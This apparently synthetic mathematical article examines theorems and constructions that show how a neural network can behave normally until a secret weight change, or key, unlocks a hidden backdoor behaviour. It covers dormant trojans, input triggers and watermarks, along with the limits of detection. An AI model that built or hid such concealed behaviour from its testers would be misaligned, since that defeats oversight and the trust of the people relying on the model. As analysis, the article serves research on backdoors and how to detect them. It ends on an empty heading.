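# Universal approximation in parameter space and hidden behaviour behind small weight changes

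## Networks, weight changes and the question

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training sets the parameters, and changing them afterwards produces a different function. In 2022 and 2023 researchers at Boston University published a theorem that a deep enough network can have parameters for which its output approximates any continuous function of both the input and a change to the weights. The researchers concluded that a network can behave normally until somebody adds one secret change, and then behave quite differently. How far that conclusion applies depends on what a network computes, what older approximation theorems guarantee, and what it means for a network to have a behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

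### What a feedforward network computes

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers, without loops. Each layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a table of weights and adds a list of constants, the biases. The literature calls this step a linear map, although the biases make it strictly an affine one. The layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each resulting number separately. The last layer usually leaves the activation out. Write W_r and b_r for the weights and biases of layer r, κ_r for the map that takes z to W_r z + b_r, and σ for the activation. A network with R layers is then

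f = κ_R ∘ σ ∘ κ_(R−1) ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ κ_1

where the circle means "applied to the result of". The layers before the last are the hidden layers, and the number of units in a layer is its width. The symbol θ (theta) stands for all the weights and biases together, as one list of numbers, and f(x; θ) for the output on input x. What stands before the semicolon comes from the user, and what stands after it comes from training.

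A network with one input, two hidden units and one output is small enough to work through by hand. Its activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In this example, the hidden units compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1), and the output is h₁ − h₂. The network has seven parameters: two weights into the hidden layer, two biases there, two weights out of it and one output bias. In that order, they are θ = (1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0). At x = 0.5 the hidden units give 0.5 and 0, and the output is 0.5. At x = 3 they give 3 and 2, and the output is 1. The function is zero for negative inputs, rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and stays at 1 for larger inputs. Without the activation, the network would be a single linear map, as any chain of linear maps is, and these parameters would give x − (x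 − 1) = 1 for every input.

Changing the sixth parameter from −1 to −2 makes the output h₁ − 2h₂. The output stays the same at every input up to 1, because h₂ is zero there. At x = 0.5, for example, it is still 0.5. But at x = 3, the output changes from 1 to 3 − 4 = −1. A tester who tried only inputs up to 1 would see no difference between the two networks.

### The universal approximation theorem

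A ReLU network with one input and two hidden units has a graph with at most two bends. More units allow more bends, and the universal approximation theorem covers the case where the number of units has no limit. In its usual form, the theorem applies to any continuous target function g, any compact set K of inputs (one that is bounded and includes its own boundary) and any tolerance ε greater than zero. Given enough hidden units, a network with only one hidden layer has some θ for which f(x; θ) differs from g(x) by less than ε at every x in K.

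In the theorem, the network is chosen after the target function and the tolerance are fixed, and it can depend on both. The theorem does not show that a single network can approximate every function.

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved universal approximation for inputs that each lie between 0 and 1 and for any continuous sigmoidal activation, meaning one that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, extended the result to every compact set of inputs and every activation that is continuous, bounded and not constant. ReLU, the activation in the example above, is neither sigmoidal nor bounded, so neither theorem covers it directly. But the ramp is continuous and tends to 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so Cybenko's theorem covers networks built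 out of ramps, and each ramp is two ReLU units. Leshno and colleagues gave the general answer in 1993. As Chong (2020) recounts in *A Closer Look at the Approximation Capabilities of Neural Networks*, they showed that a continuous activation works if and only if it is not a polynomial.

The ramp also helps show why the theorem is true. Multiplying the input weights by 10 makes it steeper, so that max(0, 10x) − max(0, 10x − 1) climbs from 0 to 1 within a tenth of a unit, which is close to a step. A step up followed by a step down makes a bump. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, uses these bumps to explain the theorem for one input. The output weights set the heights of the bumps, and enough narrow bumps side by side can approximate any continuous curve.

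Each of the conditions is necessary. The target must be continuous because the network is. If a target is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, every continuous function differs from it by at least one half somewhere, as Hornik points out. Networks can still approximate classifiers, whose labels jump at the border between two classes. Cybenko showed that a wide enough network can make the total volume of wrongly classified inputs as small as one likes, though there is no guarantee about where those inputs lie. The set of inputs must also be bounded. A ReLU network with one input has finitely many bends, and beyond the last of them it is a straight line, so its distance from a target such as x² grows without limit.

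Cybenko's version of the universal approximation theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. Chong later found that the theorem still holds when the output weights are capped, however tight the cap. Small weights in one layer therefore don't mean that a network can approximate only a few functions.

Cybenko wrote in his closing remarks that he had considered only whether an approximating network exists, and that he suspected most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Chong's upper bound shows that a network with n inputs can approximate any continuous target to within an error ε using on the order of ε^(−n) hidden units. With ten inputs, a tenfold reduction in the error multiplies that bound by ten billion. A particular target may need far fewer units, but the classical theorem does not guarantee a network of practical size.

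The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right θ. Halverson lists this as one of its two limitations, along with the missing number of neurons. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021) considers an algorithm that is given only samples of the target and the fact that networks approximate it well. To guarantee an error of ε everywhere, the algorithm needs at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples, where d is the number of inputs, even if excellent small networks exist. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) goes further and describes networks that provably exist but that no algorithm can compute.

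These negative results constrain hidden behaviour less than one might hope. The sampling bound applies to a learner who does not know the target function. Someone who plants a behaviour on purpose knows exactly which function they want, and may be able to set some of the weights directly. The size of the network still constrains them.

### Weight keys and input triggers

A weight key, written δ (delta), is a specific change to the parameters that switches a network from one behaviour to another. The locked network, f(x; θ), is the one delivered, and the unlocked network, f(x; θ + δ), is the same network with δ added to its parameters. In the worked example, δ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0), and the two networks give the same output up to x = 1 and different outputs beyond it.

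By this definition alone, a key exists between any two networks of the same shape. If their parameters are θ and θ′, the difference δ = θ′ − θ turns the first into the second. But this δ in effect contains the whole second network, and the locked network contributes nothing to it. The idea becomes interesting only when the key is restricted to a single layer, to a few entries, or to values that are small compared with those in θ.

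An input trigger is a pattern in x that sets off a hidden behaviour while θ stays the same. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *backdoor pattern* as any transformation of a data sample, or insertion into it, that sets off behaviour an adversary has specified in a poisoned model. Its example is a square of white pixels that produces a chosen label. An attacker can use a trigger just by submitting an input, whereas using a weight key requires writing to the parameters of a network already in place, which is a good deal harder. The advantage of a weight key is that the locked network need not respond to the trigger at all. A tester who sends the locked network any number of inputs observes only f(x; θ), never f(x; θ + δ).

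The question in its present form comes from two papers. In *Dormant Neural Trojans*, Fu, Kiourti and Li (2022) asked whether a backdoor could stay inactive, and so escape detectors that look for triggers, until the attacker added a secret change to the weights. In *OVLA*, Fu and Li (2023) used the same method to prove who owns a network. An owner who suspects a rival of copying a network adds the secret weight change, or key, to the suspect copy, and the unlocked network then gives specially marked inputs the labels the owner predicted. Both papers train small image classifiers to behave this way. They argue that this is possible from the parameter-space theorem, their claim that a network can approximate any continuous function of its input and a weight change jointly.

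Both designs combine a key with a trigger, so a network has four cases to get right:

| | Ordinary input | Input with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Locked network, f(x; θ) | correct label | correct label |
| Unlocked network, f(x; θ + δ) | correct label | label chosen in advance |

The theorem does not require the trigger used in these designs. It applies to continuous functions in general, so the unlocked network could just as well behave differently on every input.

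### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement that a network can hide a behaviour behind a weight key may mean any of three things.

**Some network with a hidden behaviour and a key exists.** This existence claim means that there are a θ and a δ for which, on a compact set of inputs, f(x; θ) stays close to one function and f(x; θ + δ) stays close to another. It doesn't establish that a given network has this property or show how to find one that does. A construction on paper proves the claim. The seven-parameter network is such a construction for a very modest pair of functions. The parameter-space theorem, if its proof holds, proves the claim for any pair of continuous functions.

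**This particular network has a hidden behaviour.** This claim is about a fixed θ, the file that a supplier has handed over. An approximation theorem cannot settle it, because the theorem shows only that networks with hidden behaviours can exist. Almost any network changes its behaviour under some change of weights. In the small network, adding −0.5 or 3 to the sixth parameter would also have changed the output above x = 1, and nothing in the seven parameters singles out −1 as the key. To say that a given network *has* a hidden behaviour must therefore mean something stronger, normally that somebody prepared θ with a particular δ in view. Evidence for that can come from how the supplier trained the network as well as from the parameters.

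**Nobody without the key can find it.** Whether this is true depends on what the searcher can see and how much computing power they have. With black-box access, the searcher can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets them read every parameter, copy the network and test changes on the copy. A proof would have to show that every search within the searcher's computing limits fails, which is a problem for cryptography and the theory of computation rather than approximation theory. When a detector finds nothing, the result is evidence about that detector's method and weaker evidence about other methods.

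The small network satisfies the existence claim but hides nothing from a white-box searcher, who can vary seven numbers one at a time. VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, has about 138 million parameters according to Fu and Li, too many for anyone to try every combination. That alone does not show that a search would fail. Ordinary training routinely finds useful settings in spaces of that size because it follows the slope of an error measure instead of trying values one by one. The existence of a key does not show whether someone searching for it would have such a slope to follow.

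## The parameter-space theorem and its proof

Fu and colleagues first stated the parameter-space theorem in November 2022. Fu and Li restated it in 2023 with a proof of about half a page that needs little beyond the universal approximation theorem. The idea behind the proof is sound and neat, but the theorem as worded is false. It covers every change to a layer's weights, whereas the proof covers only a much smaller family of changes. A corrected version is easy to prove and strong enough for the conclusion about hidden behaviour.

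### The statement

The theorem concerns a fully connected feedforward network, meaning one in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. The network has m inputs, n outputs and more than four hidden layers. The key δ changes the weights of a single layer, which may be any layer from the second hidden layer to the second-last layer, both included. The number of entries in δ is k. According to the theorem, for any continuous function g from R^(m+k) to R^n and any ε > 0, there is a θ for which

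sup ‖f(x; θ + δ) − g(x, δ)‖ < ε

Here R^(m+k) is the set of all lists of m + k real numbers, and "sup" is the least upper bound of the error over all x and δ.

In the classical theorem, the target is a function of the input alone. Here the target g(x, δ) also depends on the weight change δ. Each fixed δ gives a function of x that describes one behaviour. The locked network's target is g(x, 0), and the unlocked network's is g(x, δ) when δ is the key. Because g must be continuous in δ as well as in x, the theorem can provide a network that switches within a neighbourhood of the key, as small as the designer likes, but not one that switches only at the key's exact value.

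Fu and Li then draw the corollary that, for any non-zero δ of the same size as the weights of one such layer, f(x; θ) can approximate any continuous function while f(x; θ + δ) is a backdoored network. Their wording is ambiguous, because they describe δ first as "any" change and then as a key that "exists". But they add that the corollary lets their scheme work with every key a central authority might issue, so they evidently mean every non-zero δ.

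A classifier fits this framework because its last layer gives one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. The scores can be continuous even though the label changes abruptly. If the highest score in g exceeds every other score by at least 2ε, an approximation with an error below ε in each score gives the same label, because the highest score can fall by less than ε and any other score can rise by less than ε.

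### How the proof works

The proof first treats δ as an ordinary input. By the universal approximation theorem, some network h¹ with m + k inputs approximates g(x, δ) to within ε/2. However, the parameter-space theorem requires δ to be among the weights.

The first layer of h¹ computes

W₁x + W₂δ + b

where W₁ holds the weights on x, W₂ holds the weights on δ, and b holds the biases. In the term W₂δ, the entries of W₂ are weights and the entries of δ are data. The result is the same if the entries of W₂ arrive as data and the entries of δ are the weights. Fu and Li therefore construct a second network, h², which takes x alone and outputs x followed by all the entries of W₂. Those entries are constants, so h² can produce them from its biases whatever x is.

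The layer after h² has weights W₁ on the part of its input that carries x, and zeros on the part that carries the constants. Replacing the zeros with δ makes this layer compute W₁x + W₂δ + b, as the first layer of h¹ does. The remaining layers of h¹ follow unchanged, so the output is close to g(x, δ).

For example, suppose the first layer of h¹ has one unit, which computes 2x + 3δ − 1. Then h² outputs the pair (x, 3), and the next layer has weights (2, 0) and bias −1. Without the key, the next layer computes 2x − 1. A key that adds 0.5 to the second weight changes this output to 2x + 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 2x + 0.5, which is what the first layer of h¹ computes when its input δ is 0.5.

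The idea that a weight change can carry information as an input does is older than the two Boston papers. In *Meta-Learning and Universality*, Finn and Levine (2017) studied networks that learn a new task from one training example in a single step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce an error. They proved that, with suitable starting parameters, the output of a deep enough ReLU network after that step can approximate any function of the training example and a new test input. In their setting, the training example determines the weight change. They also note that a method that can set the weights freely could simply copy the training data into the first layer, provided the network has at least two hidden layers. Both results use weights as a second input, though neither concerns secrecy.

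### Bounded inputs and bounded keys

The theorem sets no limit on the size of x or δ, and it fails without one. The proof cites a result of Hornik that holds on compact sets. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines the corresponding kind of convergence, in which the largest error on each compact set shrinks to zero. A sequence of networks can converge in this sense even if each network has a large error somewhere far from the origin.

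In *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, van Nuland (2023) calls it "a common misconception" that networks can uniformly approximate every continuous function on the whole space. His counterexamples include sin x, unless the activation is tailored to it. The same function, used as g(x, 0) with one input and δ = 0, refutes the unbounded version of the parameter-space theorem. Beyond its last bend, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line. If the line is sloped, its distance from the sine curve grows without limit, and if it is horizontal, it misses the curve by at least 1 somewhere in every period.

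The key must be bounded too, because of how errors pass through the keyed layer. If h² outputs x̃ and W̃₂ in place of x and W₂, the error in that layer is

W₁(x̃ − x) + (W̃₂ − W₂)δ

and the second term grows in proportion to δ. Fu and Li require h² to be accurate to within ε/(2L), where L is the Lipschitz constant of h¹, a bound on how fast its output can change with its input. No fixed accuracy is enough when δ can be arbitrarily large, unless h² produces the constants exactly.

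So the theorem needs a compact set K of inputs and a compact set D of keys. This is barely restrictive in practice, since pixel values lie in a fixed range and any single key lies in some bounded set. However, the theorem guarantees nothing about keys outside D. Van Nuland points out that theorems of this type allow errors to grow exponentially, or worse, with the size of the input, and this includes a key that acts as an input. He also proved that one hidden layer is enough on the whole unbounded space if the target vanishes at infinity, so a designer could choose a g that vanishes at infinity and leave x and δ unbounded.

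The proof also has a smaller gap. The network h² ends in a linear layer and the keyed layer is also linear, so the combined network has no activation between them. A network of the standard form has one there. If that activation is ReLU, it replaces the negative entries of W₂ with zero, so the constants are not preserved. The repaired version below avoids this problem.

### The same numbers in every row

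A larger difficulty is the number of weights that the key can change independently. Suppose there is one input and δ has two entries, δ₁ and δ₂, and suppose the first layer of h¹ has two units. Then W₂ has four entries; call them a, b in the first row and c, d in the second. The network h² outputs (x, a, b, c, d). To reproduce the first layer of h¹, the two units of the keyed layer need these weights:

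| Unit | on x | on a | on b | on c | on d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | w₁ | δ₁ | δ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| second | w₂ | 0 | 0 | δ₁ | δ₂ |

With the biases included, the units then compute w₁x + aδ₁ + bδ₂ and w₂x + cδ₁ + dδ₂, as required. The key changes four of the layer's ten weights, but only two of those changes are independent, because every row repeats all of δ.

If the first layer of h¹ has N units, the keyed layer has N rows and m + Nk columns, so it has N(m + Nk) weights. With 10 inputs, 50 entries in the key and 100 units, it has 501,000 weights. Changing the key affects only the 5,000 weights that hold copies of its 50 numbers. The proof therefore covers tied changes, in which many weights must change together in a prescribed pattern.

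Choosing a different N also can't extend the argument to every change to a whole layer. That would require k to equal the number of weights in the layer, but the layer grows with k, and its N(m + Nk) weights always number more than k when N and m are at least 1. The corollary is nevertheless stated for a δ with the same size as the weights of a whole layer, so Fu and Li do claim the general case.

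### Why the literal reading fails

A better proof could not rescue the general case, because it has a counterexample. Write Δ for a change to all the weights of one layer, as a table with one row per unit. Let z be the list of activations that arrive at this layer for some fixed input x. The earlier layers determine z, so Δ does not affect it. With the change added, the layer computes

(W + Δ)z + b = Wz + b + Δz

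before the activation function. Everything later in the network depends on Δ only through Δz. If Δz = 0, the output is exactly the same as before the change.

When z has two or more entries, some non-zero changes Δ satisfy Δz = 0. For example, if z = (3, 4) and Δ has 0.8 and −0.6 in one row and zeros everywhere else, that row gives 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. The norm of this Δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 1.

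Now let the target be g(x, Δ) = ‖Δ‖ on the unit ball, the set of all changes with norm at most 1. This target is continuous, and the unit ball is compact. The target is 0 at Δ = 0 and 1 at the change just described, but the network gives the same output for both. No number is less than 1/2 away from both 0 and 1, so the error is at least 1/2 at one of these two points.

The argument applies to every θ, every activation function, and any number and width of other layers, so neither more training nor a larger network lowers the bound. It also applies at every input, although the invisible change may differ between inputs because z does. The bound is exact, because a network that always outputs 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2 on the unit ball.

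The same reasoning shows which sets of weights a key can control independently. If two free entries of the key belong to the same unit and multiply the activations z₁ and z₂, changing them in the proportion z₂ to −z₁ has no effect. At a given input, a key can therefore use at most one independent number per unit. For example, a layer with 1,000 units and 1,000 incoming activations has a million weights, but Δz has only 1,000 entries.

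There seems to be no published correction. *Neural network editing* (Fu, 2024), a Boston University thesis, presents the method of latent watermarks again as one of three ways to edit networks, and its abstract mentions no change to the theorem.

### A repaired version

We get a correct theorem by giving each entry of the key its own unit. The simplest way is to let the key shift biases. This repair relies on the fact that a bias can be read as a constant input to a unit, as Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) note in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*.

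**Repaired theorem.** Let K be a compact set of inputs and D a compact set of keys with k entries each. For every continuous function g on K × D and every ε > 0, there is a ReLU network with k chosen units in one hidden layer such that, when the entries of δ are added to the biases of those units, the network's output at x differs from g(x, δ) by less than ε for all x in K and δ in D.

The proof uses a number B large enough that every entry of every x in K and every δ in D lies between −B and B. The keyed layer has m + k units. The first m units carry the input. Unit i computes max(0, xᵢ + B), which equals xᵢ + B because the sum is never negative. The other k units have no incoming weights, and each has bias B. After the key is added, the jth of these outputs max(0, B + δⱼ), which equals B + δⱼ.

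The next layer therefore receives x and δ, each shifted by B, and its biases can cancel the shifts. The key can then be treated like any other input, so by the classical theorem for ReLU networks, there is one more hidden layer whose output is within ε of g(x, δ). The proof needs no Lipschitz constant, and no entry of the key appears twice.

A small network of this kind computes the distance between the input and the key, g(x, δ) = |x − δ|, for x from 0 to 1 and δ from −1 to 1. The keyed layer has two units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 1 + δ), where 1 is the original bias of the second unit. The next layer computes

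u = max(0, h₁ − h₂ + 1) and v = max(0, h₂ − h₁ − 1)

and the output is u + v. Since h₁ = x and h₂ = 1 + δ, these are max(0, x − δ) and max(0, δ − x), and their sum is |x − δ|. The locked network, with δ = 0, returns x. With δ = 1 it returns 1 − x, so the input 0.25 gives 0.75. Every value of the key in between gives another function, and the network computes all of them exactly.

The original theorem is about weights, and the repair works for them too. If a unit in the preceding hidden layer outputs the constant 1, adding δⱼ to the weight from that unit to the jth chosen unit has the same effect as adding δⱼ to the jth chosen unit's bias. This version needs a hidden layer before the keyed one to supply the constant, which is one reason to exclude the first layer.

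Written as a table, the change now has k non-zero entries in a single column. Such a table has rank 1 because all its rows are multiples of one row. Finn and Levine call the power of one gradient step on one weight matrix "quite limited" because it is always a rank-1 change, and they chain several linear layers to overcome this limit. A weight key avoids the problem because its k entries can be chosen freely and the network can include a constant for them to multiply. A rank-1 change can therefore pass all k numbers to the layers that follow.

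Chong's bound on the number of hidden units, of order ε^(−n), carries over to the repaired theorem with n replaced by m + k. At a tolerance of 0.1, each further entry of the key multiplies the bound by ten. The bound grows this way because the network has to approximate an arbitrary function of the key across the whole of D. A network that only has to distinguish two settings, locked and unlocked, can use k = 1.

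### The corollary for one fixed key

The corollary requires much less than the theorem, because the target has to be right at only two weight changes, zero and the key itself. The corollary can therefore hold for every change to a whole layer, although the theorem does not. The counterexample above used a Δ for which Δz was zero, but when Δ is fixed before the network is designed, the designer can choose the earlier layers so that Δz is not zero.

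Let Δ be any fixed non-zero change to the weights of one hidden layer, called the keyed layer. Let p and q be the behaviours wanted from the locked and unlocked networks, both continuous on a compact set K of inputs with m entries, and let ε > 0. Suppose that the keyed layer and the layer before it each have at least m + 1 units, and that a wide enough hidden layer follows. Then some θ makes f(x; θ) approximate p and f(x; θ + Δ) approximate q to within ε on K. For ReLU networks, a four-step construction proves this.

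1. **Feed the key a constant.** Pick a non-zero entry of Δ and call it s. It is a change to the weight from some unit A in the preceding layer to some unit C in the keyed layer. Let A output a constant M. Let m other units of the preceding layer carry the entries of x, shifted so that they are never negative, and let any remaining units output zero.

2. **Make C detect the key.** Give C no incoming weights in θ, only a bias. The locked network then gives C the same value for every input. The key adds sM to this value, plus contributions from the units that carry x. On K those contributions are never larger than some number S, which doesn't depend on M. If M is greater than S/|s|, the total change is never zero. A large enough bias keeps C positive in both states, so that ReLU does not erase the difference.

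3. **Keep the input readable.** Let m other units of the keyed layer each receive one entry of x with a large weight t. The key disturbs these units by adding a mixture of the entries of x and a constant. If E is the table of the mixing weights, the units now depend on x through tI + E, where I is the table that leaves every list unchanged. When t exceeds the norm of E, two different inputs cannot give the same values: if (tI + E)v were zero for some non-zero v, then t‖v‖ would equal ‖Ev‖, which is at most ‖E‖‖v‖. Large biases again keep these units positive.

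4. **Let the next layer choose.** As x ranges over K, the outputs of the keyed layer trace out one compact set in the locked network and another in the unlocked one. The two sets do not meet, because C has different values on them. Define a function that equals p(x) at the point of the first set belonging to x, and q(x) at the point of the second set belonging to x. This function is continuous on the two sets, and the Tietze extension theorem, a standard result of topology, extends it continuously to the space around them. The classical theorem then gives a hidden layer that approximates it to within ε.

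Δ must be nonzero, because the two networks are identical when Δ = 0. Its size does not matter in this argument, because if s is tiny, the designer can make M larger and the construction still works.

A continuous q whose top score is clearly higher than the others can act as a backdoor on compact sets of ordinary and triggered inputs, provided that these sets do not overlap and the classes are also separate. For the sets not to overlap, the ordinary inputs must not already contain the trigger.

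The widths in this proof are sufficient but may not be necessary. Fu and Li test their method on handwritten digits, using a network with 128 units in each hidden layer. Each image has 784 pixels, so the construction doesn't apply to this network. A classifier can still label an image correctly without preserving every pixel. When such a network learns to respond to a key, this is separate evidence that keys are possible in practice, because the result doesn't follow from either the original theorem or the repaired one.

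### The network comes after the target and the key

The order in which the choices are made determines what the theorem means. In its repaired form, the order is:

for every g and every ε, there is a θ such that, for every x in K and every δ in D, the error is less than ε.

As in the classical theorem, the designer fixes the target g and then builds a network for it. One θ works for all inputs and all keys in D, but only for that g.

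The corollary guarantees a θ for every non-zero Δ, every p and q, and every ε. The key Δ can therefore be fixed first, and any non-zero choice works. This matches the scheme of Fu and Li, in which the authority issues the key and the owner trains the network around it. In their experiments, the key is drawn at random, with every entry between 0 and 1.

Neither theorem implies that for every network θ and every behaviour q, there is a key that produces q. That claim, which swaps the order of the quantifiers, is much more alarming, but it is false for a key confined to one layer. The keyed layer depends on the input only through the activations z. If the earlier layers of a network produce the same z for two different inputs, the network's outputs for those inputs stay equal however the keyed layer is changed. No key in that layer can therefore produce a behaviour that treats the two inputs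 differently.

Williams and colleagues proved a result that comes closer to the swapped order. They draw all the weights of a network with one hidden layer at random and then freeze them. For any continuous target on a compact set, they show that a wide enough network has, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, biases that make it approximate the target. The biases work by selecting units. A sufficiently low bias keeps a ReLU unit at zero, and among a very large number of random units, some will form a good approximation once the others are held at zero. They say that their proof requires "exceedingly massive" widths, far above what their experiments needed.

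In one of those experiments, a network with 32,000 hidden units and a single set of random weights learned seven image-classification tasks, with a different list of biases for each. On most tasks it did about as well as a network of the same size with all of its roughly 25 million parameters trained, and it was significantly worse on only one. So changing the biases can redirect a network that nobody prepared for the purpose. In this experiment, though, the biases were chosen after the weights, and training fitted all 32,000 of them to each task. The corollary reverses that order. Because θ is chosen after the key, the key can be a list of random numbers that has nothing to do with the behaviour it unlocks.

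The corollary also lets p and q be chosen independently. A designer can keep p and Δ, replace q, and obtain another network whose locked behaviour is the same to within the tolerance. Fu and Li use the parameter-space theorem to make a similar point about someone who can only query the locked network. They argue that another network exists that gives nearly all clean inputs the same labels but gives most triggered inputs different labels once the same key is added. The repaired construction supports that conclusion for networks that satisfy its width conditions.

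## How a small change can switch between two behaviours

In the last section's corollary, the key was fixed, and the designer used the universal approximation theorem to build a network around it. If the designer can also choose the key, a much simpler argument works. The designer puts two networks side by side inside a larger one, one for each behaviour, and adds a few units that let only one of the two outputs through, depending on the key. No part of this network has to approximate a function of the key, and if the two networks already exist, the designer doesn't need the universal approximation theorem.

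### Two networks and a switch

Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the locked network should compute A(x) = x, and the unlocked network should compute B(x) = 1 − x. Let s be a switch that rises from 0 to 1 as the key δ goes from 0 to some small number η. The output is

max(0, A − s) + max(0, B − (1 − s))

When s = 0, the first term is A, and the second is zero because B is never more than 1. When s = 1, the first term is zero and the second is B. At x = 0.2, where A = 0.2 and B = 0.8, the terms are:

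| s | first term | second term | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The halfway output is 0.3, which is not the average of A and B. For this pair of functions the output is |x − s|, so the network belongs to the same family as the |x − δ| network in the last section. Other pairs produce different behaviours halfway, but a designer who cares only about A and B can ignore them.

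The switch itself takes three units. The keyed unit has no incoming weights and a bias of 1, so its output is u = max(0, 1 + δ). For η = 0.001, two units in the next layer compute

s₁ = max(0, 1000u − 1000) and s₂ = max(0, 1000u − 1001)

and s is s₁ − s₂, a steep ramp. A negative key leaves s at 0, and any key above 0.001 leaves it at 1. So the key is a threshold and not a secret number. The whole network has three hidden layers. The first carries x and u, the second computes A, B, s₁ and s₂, and the third computes the two terms of the output.

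The same design works for any two ReLU networks A and B whose outputs lie between 0 and some number M on the inputs of interest. The designer subtracts Ms and M(1 − s) instead of s and 1 − s. If the outputs can be negative, the designer can add a constant to make them non-negative and subtract it at the end. If one network has fewer layers, extra layers can pass its output along, because ReLU doesn't change non-negative numbers. The combined network exactly reproduces A when locked and B when unlocked, and it is about as large as the two networks together. In the repaired theorem, by contrast, each entry of the key multiplied the bound on the number of units.

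Anyone who reads the weights can see both functions and the switch. A and B occupy separate units with zero weights between them. One unit ignores the input and connects to a layer through weights of 1,000, while the other weights in that layer are 1 or −1. A reader could run B alone without learning the key.

### Random mutations that flip a network

Gajewski, Clune and colleagues (2019) stated a theorem of this kind in *Evolvability ES*, three years before the first Boston paper and for a different purpose. They worked on evolutionary algorithms, which improve a network by randomly changing its weights. These changes are called mutations. They wanted networks whose mutated copies behave in many different ways, because such networks adapt quickly to new tasks, and they meant the theorem to show that such networks can exist.

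For any two continuous functions g and h of n inputs between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a δ₂ > 0 such that, for every δ₁ between 0 and δ₂, some ReLU network with five hidden layers has the following property. Suppose every weight is mutated independently by a random amount from the same distribution, and let F(t) be the probability that a mutation is at most t. Then the mutated network is within ε of g at every input with probability at least F(δ₂) − F(δ₁), and within ε of h at every input with probability at least F(−δ₁) − F(−δ₂).

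These are the probabilities that the mutation of one particular weight lies between δ₁ and δ₂, or between −δ₂ and −δ₁. The sign of this mutation determines which behaviour appears. The weight comes from a unit with a large bias B, so a mutation of t shifts the next unit's input by about Bt. A steep subnetwork then turns the sign of this shift into one of two signals, and each signal shuts off one of the two subnetworks that approximate g and h.

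Gajewski and colleagues give only a proof sketch, and it has gaps. The unit that receives the shift has to output negative values for negative mutations, which a ReLU unit can't do, although a positive bias would fix this. A more serious problem is that the other weights mutate too. If N other weights must each stay within δ₂ of their original values, the probability that they all do is (F(δ₂) − F(−δ₂)) to the power N. For a large network this is close to zero unless mutations are rarely or never larger than δ₂. If the layers are fully connected, the large bias also magnifies the mutations of the weights that lead from the same unit to the rest of the next layer. The last line of the sketch uses g for both signs, evidently by mistake.

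None of this matters for a weight key, because whoever adds the key changes one chosen weight and leaves the others alone. The theorem still fits a locked network badly, because with no mutation the switch is between its two settings, where the theorem guarantees neither g nor h. The toy switch avoids this problem because its value without a mutation is s = 0.

Gajewski and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units to control simulated walking robots. In the two-dimensional task, random mutations of a single trained network produced some controllers that walked forwards and others that walked backwards. So training can find a network that mutations can switch between behaviours, without anyone designing it by hand to do this.

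### How much gain a small key needs

The mutations in the walking experiments had a standard deviation of only 0.02 per weight, but each network had about 166,700 parameters, so the norm of a whole mutation was about 0.02 × √166,700, or roughly 8. The random keys of Fu and Li are even larger. If their entries are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a key for a layer of 128 by 128 weights has a norm of about 74.

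How far a key can move the output depends on the key's norm and on the layers around it. As before, let Δ be a change to the weights of one layer, layer r, and let z be the activations that layer receives for an input x. We can then follow the difference between the locked and unlocked networks through the later layers.

1. The sums in the keyed layer differ by Δz, whose norm is at most ‖Δ‖‖z‖.
2. ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so the difference is no larger after the activation.
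3. The next layer multiplies the difference by its weights W, and the biases cancel. This enlarges the difference by a factor of at most ‖W‖, the operator norm, which is the most that W can lengthen any list of numbers.

Repeating the last two steps up to the output gives

‖f(x; θ + Δ) − f(x; θ)‖ ≤ ‖W_R‖ ⋯ ‖W_(r+1)‖ · ‖Δ‖ · ‖z‖

The gain, the factor by which later layers enlarge the change, is at most the product of those layers' norms. If the key has norm 0.001 and z has norm 1, the output can move by 1 only if this product is at least 1,000. One layer of norm 1,000 could supply it, or ten layers of norm 2 each. If z has norm 10, the minimum product falls to 100, so a designer can also put part of the amplification before the key.

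In the toy network, the later layers have norms of 1000√2, √5 and √2, whose product is about 4,470. For a key of 0.001, the bound on the change in output is therefore about 4.5, but the largest actual change is 1. The bound is loose because it is calculated as if every layer amplified the difference as much as it can.

Bounds that cover changes to every layer at once can be far looser. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues quote one in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024). It applies to networks with L layers, at most N units per layer and layer norms of at most R. If no weight changes by more than t and no input entry is larger than 1, the output changes by at most (N + 1)·N·L²·R^(L−1)·t. For five layers of 100 units with R = 2, the factor in front of t is 4,040,000. If every weight changes by 0.001, the bound limits the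 output change only to 4,040, so it rules out very little.

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. *Cert-LAS* (2026) reports tests on SleeperMark, a hidden ownership mark for models that turn text into images. A random change to the weights needed a magnitude of 0.009 to noticeably weaken detection of the mark, but a change chosen to do damage needed only 0.0003, one-thirtieth of that. The designer of a weight key can also choose the direction of the change, and can shape the network to suit the key.

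### The same network at another scale

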